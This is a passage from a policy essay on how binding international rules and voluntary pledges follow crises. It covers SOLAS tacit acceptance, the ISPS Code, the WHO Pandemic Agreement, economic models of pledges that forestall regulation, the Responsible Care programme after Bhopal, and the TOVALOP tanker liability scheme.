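The attacks also raised the fear that terrorists would use a ship as a weapon or hide one in a container. Governments responded through the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which dates back to the sinking of the *Titanic*. Amendments to an earlier version needed active acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and several adopted in the late 1960s never entered into force. The current version, from 1974, therefore allows tacit acceptance for most technical rules:

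1. A government proposes an amendment, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, circulates it to all parties. If the IMO's safety committee is to consider it, this happens at least six months in advance.
2. The parties adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, either in the committee or at a special conference.
3. A period for objections begins. It lasts two years unless the parties choose a shorter one, which must be at least a year.
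4. The amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Six months later it enters into force for every party that has not objected.

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment that the parties have adopted takes effect if they do nothing further. Delay and fading interest therefore help the amendment, whereas they can keep a country out of an ordinary treaty because its parliament never votes to ratify it.

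A conference of SOLAS parties adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code) on 12 December 2002, 15 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The conference gave parties a short period to object, ending on 1 January 2004. Too few objected to stop the code, and it became binding on 1 July 2004, almost three years after the attacks.

The code is fairly deep, since its requirements were new to most ships and ports. Ships on international voyages, except small cargo vessels, must have a security plan, a trained security officer and a certificate. Ports that serve them need plans and officers too. A country can detain a ship that does not comply, or refuse it entry, without relying on the ship's home state to enforce the code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2003 that the measures would cost shipping companies at least $1.3 billion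 initially and about $730 million a year afterwards. But the second part of the code is guidance that SOLAS does not make mandatory.

Maritime security rules also began as voluntary guidance. After hijackers seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, the IMO issued guidelines recommending security plans and security officers for passenger ships and the ports they used. These remained voluntary for 16 years. The main change after 2001 was that the United States wanted binding rules and was going to impose its own on foreign ships anyway. Congress passed a maritime security law a month before the IMO conference that adopted a binding code. Other governments were therefore choosing between a common code and American requirements, rather than making the usual choice between a treaty and nothing.

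### COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, called for a pandemic treaty in November 2020, and more than twenty national leaders supported the idea in a joint article in March 2021. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a negotiating body, which missed its May 2024 deadline but agreed on a text in April 2025. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it and none against, with 11 abstaining.

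The WHO describes its Pandemic Agreement as legally binding, but as of December 2026 it does not bind any country. No country has signed or ratified it, because it cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts a missing annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

The annex covers pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as donations. Many developing countries see this exchange as the main point of the agreement because richer countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

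Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system with a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO and legally binding contracts, but the proposals differ on where samples and data should be held and when a user should start to owe benefits. Another dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or set only minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 states, many of them African, submitted drafts of complete standard contracts in December 2025.

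Progress since then has been slow. At the September 2026 round, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but others did. That month, one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November, France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After the latest round, WHO gave May 2027 as the target (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Even if negotiators meet it, ratification will start more than seven years after the pandemic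 began.

Negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement lacked several advantages present in the earlier cases. They had no existing draft that covered the whole subject, and the closest model for the annex was a 2011 WHO framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines, which is not a treaty. The benefit-sharing rules redistribute valuable goods, so poorer countries gain partly at the expense of richer countries and their drug companies. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating. The other members adopted the agreement without it, but a benefit-sharing system will be weaker if the American government and American vaccine makers stay out.

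The WHO also used a faster procedure to make binding rules after the same pandemic. Its International Health Regulations, which cover how countries report and respond to outbreaks, bind members unless they opt out by a deadline, much like SOLAS amendments. In June 2024 the Assembly adopted amendments to the Regulations that created, among other things, a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments entered into force for most members in September 2025, within 16 months of adoption, although the United States rejected them. The Pandemic Agreement has still not opened for signature 18 months after its adoption. Procedure cannot fully explain this difference, because the two sets of rules also differ in content.

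### Conditions that recur

The table measures time from each shock. For COVID-19, the starting point is the WHO's declaration of an international emergency in January 2020. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has its own row because it took much longer than the other two nuclear treaties.

| Case | Time to adoption; to binding force | Existing treaty machinery | Draft text ready | Depth of duties | Support of major powers |
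|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions (1986) | 5 months; 6 and 10 months | IAEA as a forum, but each state had to consent | Yes, the guidelines | Shallow: inform others, answer requests | Yes, once notice of weapons accidents was optional |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | 8 years; 10½ years | Same | Partly, IAEA safety principles | Shallow: general principles and reports | Yes, for general principles |
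| Resolution 1373 (2001) | 17 days; immediately | UN Charter, no new consent needed | Yes, the 1999 financing convention | Deep: new crimes and asset freezes | Yes, unanimous |
| ISPS Code (2002) | 15 months; almost 3 years | SOLAS, silence counts as consent | Partly, the 1986 guidelines | Deep: plans, officers, certificates | Yes, led by the United States |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Over 5 years; not in force | WHO can adopt treaties, but each state must ratify | No | Mixed, central annex unfinished | Divided, United States left the talks |

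In the three cases that quickly produced agreement, governments already had at least part of a text to work from and no major power stood in the way. Fukushima fits this pattern, since a draft and a treaty were not enough to produce binding law once the United States objected. The two texts with the most demanding duties went through procedures that states had accepted decades earlier, so they did not need new ratification. Where each state had to consent afresh, the rules that were agreed quickly imposed only light duties.

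Four cases can show little more than that these explanations are plausible. If each of the last four columns is treated as a yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most a quarter of them. Two of the cases are not independent, because they come from the same shock, when sympathy for the United States was unusually strong. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a major power that wants a rule will help prepare the draft and look for the fastest procedure. That makes it hard to tell whether the 1999 financing convention sped up Resolution 1373 or whether American pressure would have produced a similar text within weeks anyway. The cases also do not show how often governments had a draft, a procedure and the support of the major powers and still settled for a pledge.

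## How a pledge can weaken the demand for binding rules

The pressure-relief reading has to explain why people who wanted a law before a pledge would stop pressing for one afterwards. Economists have worked out an explanation for the case of companies facing national legislation, and most of the evidence also comes from that setting. This evidence consists of formal models, a few survey experiments, and many studies of one programme that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984.

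### A campaign that no longer pays

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary action by companies affects campaigns for stricter rules. Winning a law is expensive because consumers have to organise, raise money and lobby against companies that are usually organised already. In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard. If they stay out, the voluntary level stands. Because the companies move first, they can clean up just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile for consumers.

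Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would deliver 10 units of protection, each worth 2 to campaigners, and that a campaign costs 6 and is certain to succeed. Without a pledge, campaigning brings them a net gain of 20 − 6 = 14, so they campaign and the law passes. If the companies promise 7 units, a law would add only 3 more, worth 6, which is exactly what the campaign costs. Campaigning would then bring no net gain, so the campaigners don't campaign and the law doesn't pass.

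If the companies keep their promise, the campaigners lose nothing. Their 7 units are worth 14, the same as the law would have been worth to them after they paid for the campaign. The companies provide 7 units instead of 10 and save the cost of lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which voluntary action, when it occurs, leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included.

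If the companies deliver only 4 units, the campaigners end with 8. They could still campaign for the 6 missing units, which are worth 12, and if the campaign still costs 6, the pledge will only have delayed the law. But campaigns probably cost least just after a shock, when the public is attentive. If the cost has risen to 13 by the time anyone discovers the shortfall, a campaign would cost more than the missing units are worth, and the campaigners are left with 8 when they could have had 14.

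Campaigners who suspect that the companies will deliver less than they promise will discount the promise. If they think there is a 25% chance that the companies will deliver only 4 units, a promise of 7 will not stop them, and the companies have to promise 8. Distrust therefore makes preemption more costly for the companies, provided that campaigners have some basis for their distrust.

A campaign can also fail. If it has a chance *p* of winning the law, and the companies keep their pledge when it loses, the campaign is no longer worthwhile once the pledge reaches 10 − 3/*p* units.

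| Chance that a campaign wins the law | Smallest pledge that stops the campaign |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 units |
| 75% | 6 units |
| 50% | 4 units |
| 40% | 2.5 units |
| 30% | None needed |

Companies can pledge less to prevent a law when the law is less likely to pass. A company whose lobbying lowers the odds from 75% to 50% can cut its pledge by a third, so lobbying against a law and pledging to behave well can be parts of the same strategy.

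Maxwell and colleagues also looked at American data on toxic chemicals. Where membership of conservation groups grew, which they took as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, companies reduced their releases. This fits the model, although companies may also have been responding to customers or employees who had come to care more about the environment. The finding is evidence that the threat of legislation leads companies to act voluntarily, but only indirect evidence that voluntary action then prevents legislation.

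### Waiting for companies to act first

In the basic model, campaigners either get a law or they don't. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models events over time and also lets activists use boycotts. Self-regulation saves the government the administrative cost of regulating, but its possibility also causes delay, because a regulator who thinks a company may act on its own has a reason to wait.

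In Egorov and Harstad's model, who gains from boycotts and voluntary action depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit because there would otherwise be no restraint at all. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to forestall regulation, which leaves activists worse off and companies better off than if the regulator had been the only source of pressure. Egorov and Harstad think the model fits the broad difference between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, where public regulation is more common.

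There is seldom an international regulator of any kind, which on this model strengthens the case for pledges. When activists win a promise from clothing brands about factories in a country with weak labour inspection, it probably displaces little regulation. The risk of displacing binding rules is greater in the months after a shock, when a government or an international body is already drafting them.

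### Experiments on public support

In both models, people react to a pledge by calculating what a law would add. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how people actually react, with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

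Malhotra (2019) describes the design in a summary for Stanford's business school. Respondents first said how far they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme and answered again. Demanding programmes called for containers made of 70% recycled material, and weak ones called for 30%. Participation also varied, from half the companies in the industry to all of them.

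Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter regulation in all three groups. Malhotra illustrates the size of the effect with simulations of how often the supporters of regulation would win.

| Voluntary programme | Supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% of cases |
| Weak standard, all companies | 16% |
| Demanding standard, all companies | 4% |

The weak standard had an effect of 52 percentage points, about four-fifths of the demanding standard's 64. These figures describe which side wins, not the share of people who changed their minds. When the two sides are closely matched, a small shift in opinion can change the winner in many cases.

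The number of companies that joined mattered more than the standard they agreed to. In the working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published article, they reported more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all of them did. Malhotra suggests that an industry-wide programme looks like a true substitute for regulation. If some companies refuse to join, campaigners can make the obvious argument that a law is needed to deal with them.

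The respondents answered the survey minutes after reading about a pledge that nobody had yet broken. Outside a survey, campaigners would attack the pledge, journalists might report that companies were ignoring it, and most voters would never learn what share of the industry had signed. The experiments make it plausible that a pledge reduces demand for law in the short run, but they provide little evidence on whether the effect lasts for the years it takes to pass legislation.

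A second pair of studies provides evidence that voluntary action can instead strengthen the demand for binding rules. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, examined whether people became more or less willing to see the law require practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs once companies had adopted them. A company's announcement might lead people to conclude that the private sector was already dealing with the problem, or it might persuade them that the problem needed regulation. They found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, though the effect varied with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

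The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different kinds of laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the pledge, such as a ban on plastic packaging when companies had promised only to use recycled plastic. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies were already doing. A pledge could plausibly weaken support for a stricter law while strengthening support for one that copies the pledge. If so, rules that companies have already accepted are easier to make binding, and the pledge limits how strict the later law is. Neither team designed its experiments to test this, and differences in the topics or respondents might explain the results just as well.

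Companies can also have their own reasons to want a law. Dana and Nadler cite theoretical work in which a company adopts a costly standard to trigger regulation that raises its rivals' costs. Regulators may also demand more from companies that advertise their good behaviour.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one company hurt the reputation of others, even those that were careful.

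The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Adopting it was a condition of membership for the association's roughly 180 companies, which made most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices and covered pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, the handling of products by suppliers and customers, and relations with nearby communities.

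The codes set out detailed procedures but required almost no specific results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

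This was partly a legal problem, since antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. Some scholars also thought punishment was unnecessary, because executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings, new norms might take hold inside companies, and members could teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste. Sceptics expected the worst polluters to join to protect their reputations and then do little, because membership made all companies look alike to outsiders.

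King and Lenox tested these expectations with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their releases of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, a period that included several years before and after the programme began. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

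Companies were more likely to take part if they were larger, better known or more focused on chemicals, or if they polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. In one of their two main models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The other model compares each company with itself, to remove fixed differences between members and non-members, and it showed no statistically significant effect. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this second model could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

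Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so if those with the hardest pollution problems were the keenest to sign up, the programme would look worse than it was. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the circumstances of a company's other plants as something that would affect its decision to join without affecting emissions at the plant under study. If Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and all its plants join with it. That pressure does not by itself reduce emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

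A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the programme did not reduce pollution per employee. Some estimates showed members' plants releasing 7–9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants outside the programme. The version published in 2013, which covered more plants, found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution. That is roughly the amount the sector would normally cut in four years, at 4% a year.

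The method works only if pollution-cutting techniques don't spread between plants of the same company. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the comparison would be inaccurate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, and their finding agrees with King and Lenox's at least in showing no benefit.

The results for accidents are very different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

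The programme reduced accidents but did not improve emissions, probably because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, injures its own staff and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, few of whom notice. If so, the companies kept the parts of the pledge that were in their own interest. Those parts were also the closest to what had gone wrong at Bhopal, which counts in the programme's favour.

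### Outside certification

The industry had changed the programme by 2002, when Lenox presented further research showing that members were improving more slowly. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. The industry also cited the UN's Johannesburg summit on sustainable development, which had just formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. Governments had thus endorsed the programme in a non-binding text two years after the best available study found no effect on emissions.

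From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of the programme's accident record. Companies could no longer just grade themselves, which had been the most obvious gap. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. He thinks effective programmes usually need both impartial checks and an outside threat, from campaign groups or the government.

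The two pollution studies' emissions data end in 1996 and 2001, so their findings are not evidence against the programme in its present form. But certification did not turn the pledge into an emissions limit. An auditor can confirm that a company has the required management system without checking whether it has cut pollution by a particular amount.

### The laws that passed anyway

The record after Bhopal gives only modest support to the view that a voluntary pledge reduces pressure for binding rules. Evidence that a pledge failed to reduce emissions does not show that it prevented a law.

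In 1985 the trade association started a voluntary programme to help communities near chemical plants plan for emergencies, but Congress still passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The act required companies to tell local planners what hazardous chemicals they held and to report their toxic releases every year, and these reports became the Toxics Release Inventory. Responsible Care began in 1988, so it could not have stopped this law. It also did not stop Congress from amending the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require accident prevention plans at plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, along with technology standards for toxic air pollutants.

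The programme may still have made these or later rules weaker. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who used confidential documents from the trade association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. The documents are evidence of what the industry wanted, but whether it succeeded is harder to establish.

Chemical plant security is a better example of a case where a pledge may have delayed a law. In June 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, the industry's trade association adopted its own security code. The next month, a US Senate committee unanimously approved a bill that would have made chemical plants assess and reduce their vulnerability to terrorists. Companies lobbied against the bill, and it never reached a vote in the full Senate. Congress did not authorize the government to regulate security at high-risk plants until October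 2006. Egorov and Harstad's model would predict this sequence of a pledge, a delay and then a law. But the companies' lobbying might have defeated the bill without any code, and by 2006 the association was supporting federal rules, which would also bind competitors that had not joined.

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because the 1986 law made companies report to the register that both pollution studies use. If the industry had managed to replace that law with voluntary reporting, members could still have described their own progress, but outsiders would have had no independent series of figures to check those claims against.

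### Soft law against an existing treaty

Governments can use soft law to preempt a law that does not exist yet. In the 2010 article that sets out the usual advantages of soft law, Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use it against law already in force. Most scholars had treated binding and non-binding texts either as alternatives that governments choose between according to circumstances, or as complements, where one leads to the other or fills in its details. Both views tend to assume that governments want broadly the same thing and disagree mainly about how to get it.

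Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to weaken binding rules where powerful states disagree about who should benefit and several international bodies cover the same subject. A government that dislikes a binding rule can go to a friendlier body, sponsor a declaration or guideline that favors its own position, and then cite it whenever anyone has to interpret the rule. This makes the treaty's meaning less certain without changing its text.

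Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified crops. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, a country that restricts imports for health reasons generally needs a scientific risk assessment. This suited the United States, which exported the crops. The EU wanted more room for precaution and other considerations, and sought wording that allowed this in other bodies, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets voluntary international food standards.

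The Codex standards are voluntary, but the trade agreement presumes that a country following them is complying with its obligations, so a Codex recommendation could help to decide a trade dispute. Governments began to fight over Codex texts almost as hard as they would over a treaty. As a result, Codex lost some of the flexibility that makes soft law attractive. The competing texts also made the trade rules harder to apply with confidence. Shaffer and Pollack describe these changes as the hardening of soft law and the softening of hard law.

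Undercutting a treaty can sometimes do good. In 2001 trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Developing countries had pushed for this because they wanted to override drug patents during the AIDS epidemic without facing legal challenges. Lawyers still debate the declaration's legal status, but it strengthened one reading of the binding agreement over another, and many people thought the result was an improvement.

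A pledge made after a crisis can be risky even when a treaty already exists. A vague declaration adopted after an accident could be used to argue that the treaty's older, stricter duty was never meant to apply to accidents of that kind. The treaty's opponents would be likely sponsors of such a declaration, so it matters who drafted it.

### When a pledge is the most anyone could get

Defenders of pledges reply that critics compare pledges with a law that was never going to pass. The numbers in the first example partly support this reply. If a campaign has only a 50% chance of success, campaigning without a pledge is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average. A pledge of 4 units, just enough to stop the campaign, is worth 8 if the companies keep it. The campaigners give up their chance of the full 10 units but are still better off.

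Many activists seem to have reasoned this way. Dana and Nadler report that American campaigners turned from legislatures to companies partly because federal legislation is slow and easy to block. Companies then adopted private certification schemes, at least partly under pressure from activists. Dana and Nadler cite an estimate that these schemes govern 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries. It would be odd to count all of this coverage as a loss because parliaments might in theory have legislated.

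The reply depends on an accurate estimate of what was obtainable, but the people best placed to make that estimate often have an interest in a low one. Legislators who oppose a bill can truthfully report that it lacks the votes. A bill may have failed because it never had a chance, or because a pledge gave wavering members a reason to wait. The same question arises over the AI bill blocked in the US Senate in September 2026. The most useful evidence comes from before the pledge, such as committee votes, the number of sponsors, and whether companies were lobbying hard, since they do not usually spend much money on defeating a bill they expect to fail.

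Binding rules that can't be passed now may also become possible later. The Senate committee's bill on chemical security failed in 2002, but Congress passed a version of the idea four years later. A pledge that expires or comes up for review after a few years therefore does less damage than one that presents the matter as settled, because it gives campaigners another occasion to ask for more.

### From industries to treaties

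Almost all of this evidence concerns companies in one country with a working legislature. It can show that a pledge sometimes reduces demand for stricter rules and that companies can sign up without reducing their pollution, but applying it to treaties requires some care.

A legislature can bind an unwilling company by majority vote, but nobody can bind an unwilling state outside special procedures such as those of the Security Council. The threat of binding rules, on which the preemption model depends, is therefore usually weaker against states. Under the model, a small pledge should then be enough to prevent a treaty. Campaigners also lose less when this happens, since they probably would not have obtained the treaty anyway.

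In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies make the pledge and a government would make the law, whereas in diplomacy the same governments do both. A foreign minister who prefers a declaration can have the ministry spend its time on that and leave the treaty off the agenda, even if the public still wants a treaty. Surveys of voters and activists would not detect this kind of preemption. They would also miss cases where the public has lost interest but a group of determined small states keeps pressing, as some did on climate after Copenhagen.

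The finding about participation is more worrying when applied to states. International bodies that work by consensus tend to produce texts that nearly every member supports, and diplomats regard broad support as a success. If people react to pledges by states as Malhotra and colleagues' respondents reacted to pledges by companies, a weak declaration with almost universal support would reduce demand for a treaty more than a strict one signed by half the world. The experiments did not include pledges by states, so this is a guess.

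Broken promises can also be hard to detect. American researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, plant by plant, over more than a decade. When every government signs a declaration, there are no non-signatories to compare them with, and few declarations come with a compulsory register of what the signatories have done. Campaigners who were promised 7 units of protection might not learn for many years that they had received 4.

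## How pledges become binding rules

The content of a pledge becomes binding only when someone with the power to bind others takes it up. After past disasters, treaty negotiators have reused non-binding texts, as they did with the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl. Legislatures have copied such texts into law, as some have recently done with promises by AI companies, and companies have written them into contracts, which courts or arbitrators can enforce. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, a statute binds everyone it covers, and a contract binds only those who sign.

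### Tanker owners and the 1969 treaty

On 18 March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted the coasts of England and France. The two governments spent more than $16 million on the clean-up, but the company responsible and its insurers settled for only $7.2 million, according to *Compensation for Oil Pollution at Sea*, a law review article from 1975. The ship's owner was a Bermudian company beyond the normal reach of English courts, and Britain could press its claim only because a sister ship was arrested when it called at Singapore four months later. Most tankers at the time belonged to companies with a single ship, the maritime lawyer Patrick Griggs explains in *"Torrey Canyon", 45 Years On*, so there was usually no sister ship to arrest. In the United States, the owner could argue that it owed no more than the value of what remained of the vessel, a lifeboat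 worth $50.

Britain immediately asked the UN's shipping agency, now called the IMO, to change the law, and the agency began drafting a treaty. Meanwhile, seven oil companies prepared a voluntary scheme called TOVALOP, the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution. If a member's tanker spilled oil, the owner would either remove the oil or repay governments' reasonable clean-up costs, up to a limit based on the ship's size. Members had to insure themselves against these costs. According to ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the federation that administered the scheme, TOVALOP took effect in October 1969, when the owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined, and the share reached 80% within six months.

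Griggs recalls a breakfast in Cape Town in May 1968 at which senior lawyers from BP and Shell discussed the need for a voluntary scheme, to persuade countries with vulnerable coastlines not to pass their own laws. He gathered that these talks had begun before the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground. South Africa was a particular worry, because tankers had caused several spills on the route around the Cape. TOVALOP was therefore partly an attempt to preempt a patchwork of national laws, not the treaty. The attempt failed in the United States. Congress made tanker owners liable for clean-up costs in 1970, and 21 coastal states had their own rules by 1983, according to GAO's *International Oil Pollution* (1983).

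Governments adopted the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage in November 1969, a few weeks after TOVALOP took effect. ITOPF probably overstates the influence of the industry's schemes when it describes them as the basis for the oil pollution treaties. Griggs confirms that the delegates had the text of TOVALOP in front of them, but *A Progress Report on the International Convention on Civil Liability* (1975) traces the treaty to two other drafts, one from the UN agency and one from an international association of maritime lawyers.

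The treaty was also stricter than the scheme, because owners had to pay for pollution even if they were not at fault, with a few exceptions such as war. A British minister told Parliament in December 1975 that TOVALOP made owners liable only if they were at fault, although they had to prove that they were not (Hansard, 1975). According to ITOPF's history, TOVALOP imposed strict liability from the start, but this seems to fit the later version better. The treaty also covered private victims, such as the owners of polluted property, whereas the original scheme paid only for clean-up.

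The compensation limits were still low. TOVALOP's original limit was $100 per ton of the ship's size, and the treaty's was about $134. For the *Torrey Canyon*, at 61,263 gross tons, the limit would have been roughly $6.1 million under TOVALOP and $8.2 million under the treaty. Even the treaty would have covered only about half of what the two governments spent. States therefore agreed on a second treaty in 1971, which created a compensation fund financed by a levy on companies that received large amounts of oil by sea. The oil industry set up its own top-up scheme, CRISTAL, the same year.

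### Why the tanker scheme ended

The liability treaty entered into force in June 1975. It displaced TOVALOP, the tanker owners' voluntary scheme, in countries that had ratified it. There were 32 of these by 1977, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). The owners then had to decide what to offer in other countries, and in 1978 they rewrote TOVALOP to mirror the treaty.

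Their insurers had been reluctant. Bessemer Clark reports in *The Future of Tovalop* that they objected because countries that had not bothered to join the treaty would gain its rights without taking on its burdens, such as certifying that ships had insurance. This is the pressure-relief argument applied to ratification, because a government that can get most of a treaty's benefits without joining has less reason to put it before parliament.

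GAO found that the United States relied heavily on the voluntary schemes while the Senate declined to approve either treaty. Senators objected mainly that the treaties' coverage and limits were too low, and GAO does not report that the schemes had persuaded them to wait. The schemes may have made refusal easier without being the reason for it. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed its own Oil Pollution Act instead of joining the treaties.

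TOVALOP was legally voluntary, but customers and ports often required owners to join. The UK P&I Club's *TOVALOP* (1996), a circular from a shipowners' insurer, describes a standard charter contract clause in which owners guaranteed that their ships took part. Some port authorities demanded a TOVALOP certificate before they let a tanker load or unload. An owner who stayed out could lose business, which helps explain why the scheme covered 97% of tanker tonnage by the end.

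ITOPF's members voted in November 1996 to end the scheme, and it lapsed on 20 February 1997. New versions of the two treaties, with higher limits and wider coverage, had entered into force in May 1996. IOPC Funds' *Report of the Director* (1997), from the organisations that pay compensation under the fund treaties, says the boards of the voluntary schemes thought the spread of the treaties had made the schemes less relevant. The boards also believed, as insurers had objected earlier, that keeping the schemes could discourage the remaining governments from ratifying the treaties.

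Ending the voluntary pledges carried a risk for countries outside the treaties. Knott (1997), in *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*, reported that 97 of the IMO's 155 members had adopted the liability treaty. In the other countries, an insurer warned, a shipowner might now walk away from a spill and leave the victims to sue a company whose only asset was a wreck. Many in the industry hoped this risk would push the remaining governments to ratify.

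There is little evidence on whether it did. Nine states belonged to the new fund treaty when it entered into force in May 1996, and 26 had ratified it by October 1997. But many of these were switching from the old fund treaty, and IOPC Funds names only three recent joiners that had not belonged to it. Membership of the liability treaty had also grown while TOVALOP was running, from 32 countries in 1977 to 97 in 1997, or about three a year. The scheme therefore did not stop countries from ratifying, though it may have slowed them.

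The treaties might have spread faster if governments had made them easier to join. Governments agreed on improvements in 1984, but too few states ratified the changes for them to take effect. The 1992 versions kept the same substance but lowered the threshold for entry into force, according to IOPC Funds' *1995 English Annual Report* (1995). The delay was at least partly due to the treaties' design.

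### Port inspections after the Amoco Cadiz

The supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany on 16 March 1978 and spilled 223,000 tonnes of crude oil. Several western European maritime authorities were then about to start a modest joint inspection scheme, mainly for crews' living and working conditions. According to the Paris MoU, the organisation that runs the scheme's successor, the public outcry over the spill led them to prepare a wider agreement on safety and pollution. Fourteen countries took part in a ministerial conference in December 1980 (Paris MoU, 2021). The authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982, and it took effect that July.

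The memorandum did not create new standards for ships. Treaties such as SOLAS already set them, and the country where a ship is registered, its flag state, has the main responsibility for enforcing them. Many flag states did this badly, so the countries whose ports the ships visited agreed to check them as well:

1. Each authority aimed to inspect 25% of the individual foreign ships that entered its ports in a year.
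2. Inspectors checked a ship's certificates and general condition, and looked more closely if they had clear grounds for suspicion.
3. They could detain a dangerous ship until the owner had the defects repaired.
4. They entered the results in a shared database, Sirenac. Inspectors at the next port could look the ship up and normally left it alone if it had passed within the previous six months.

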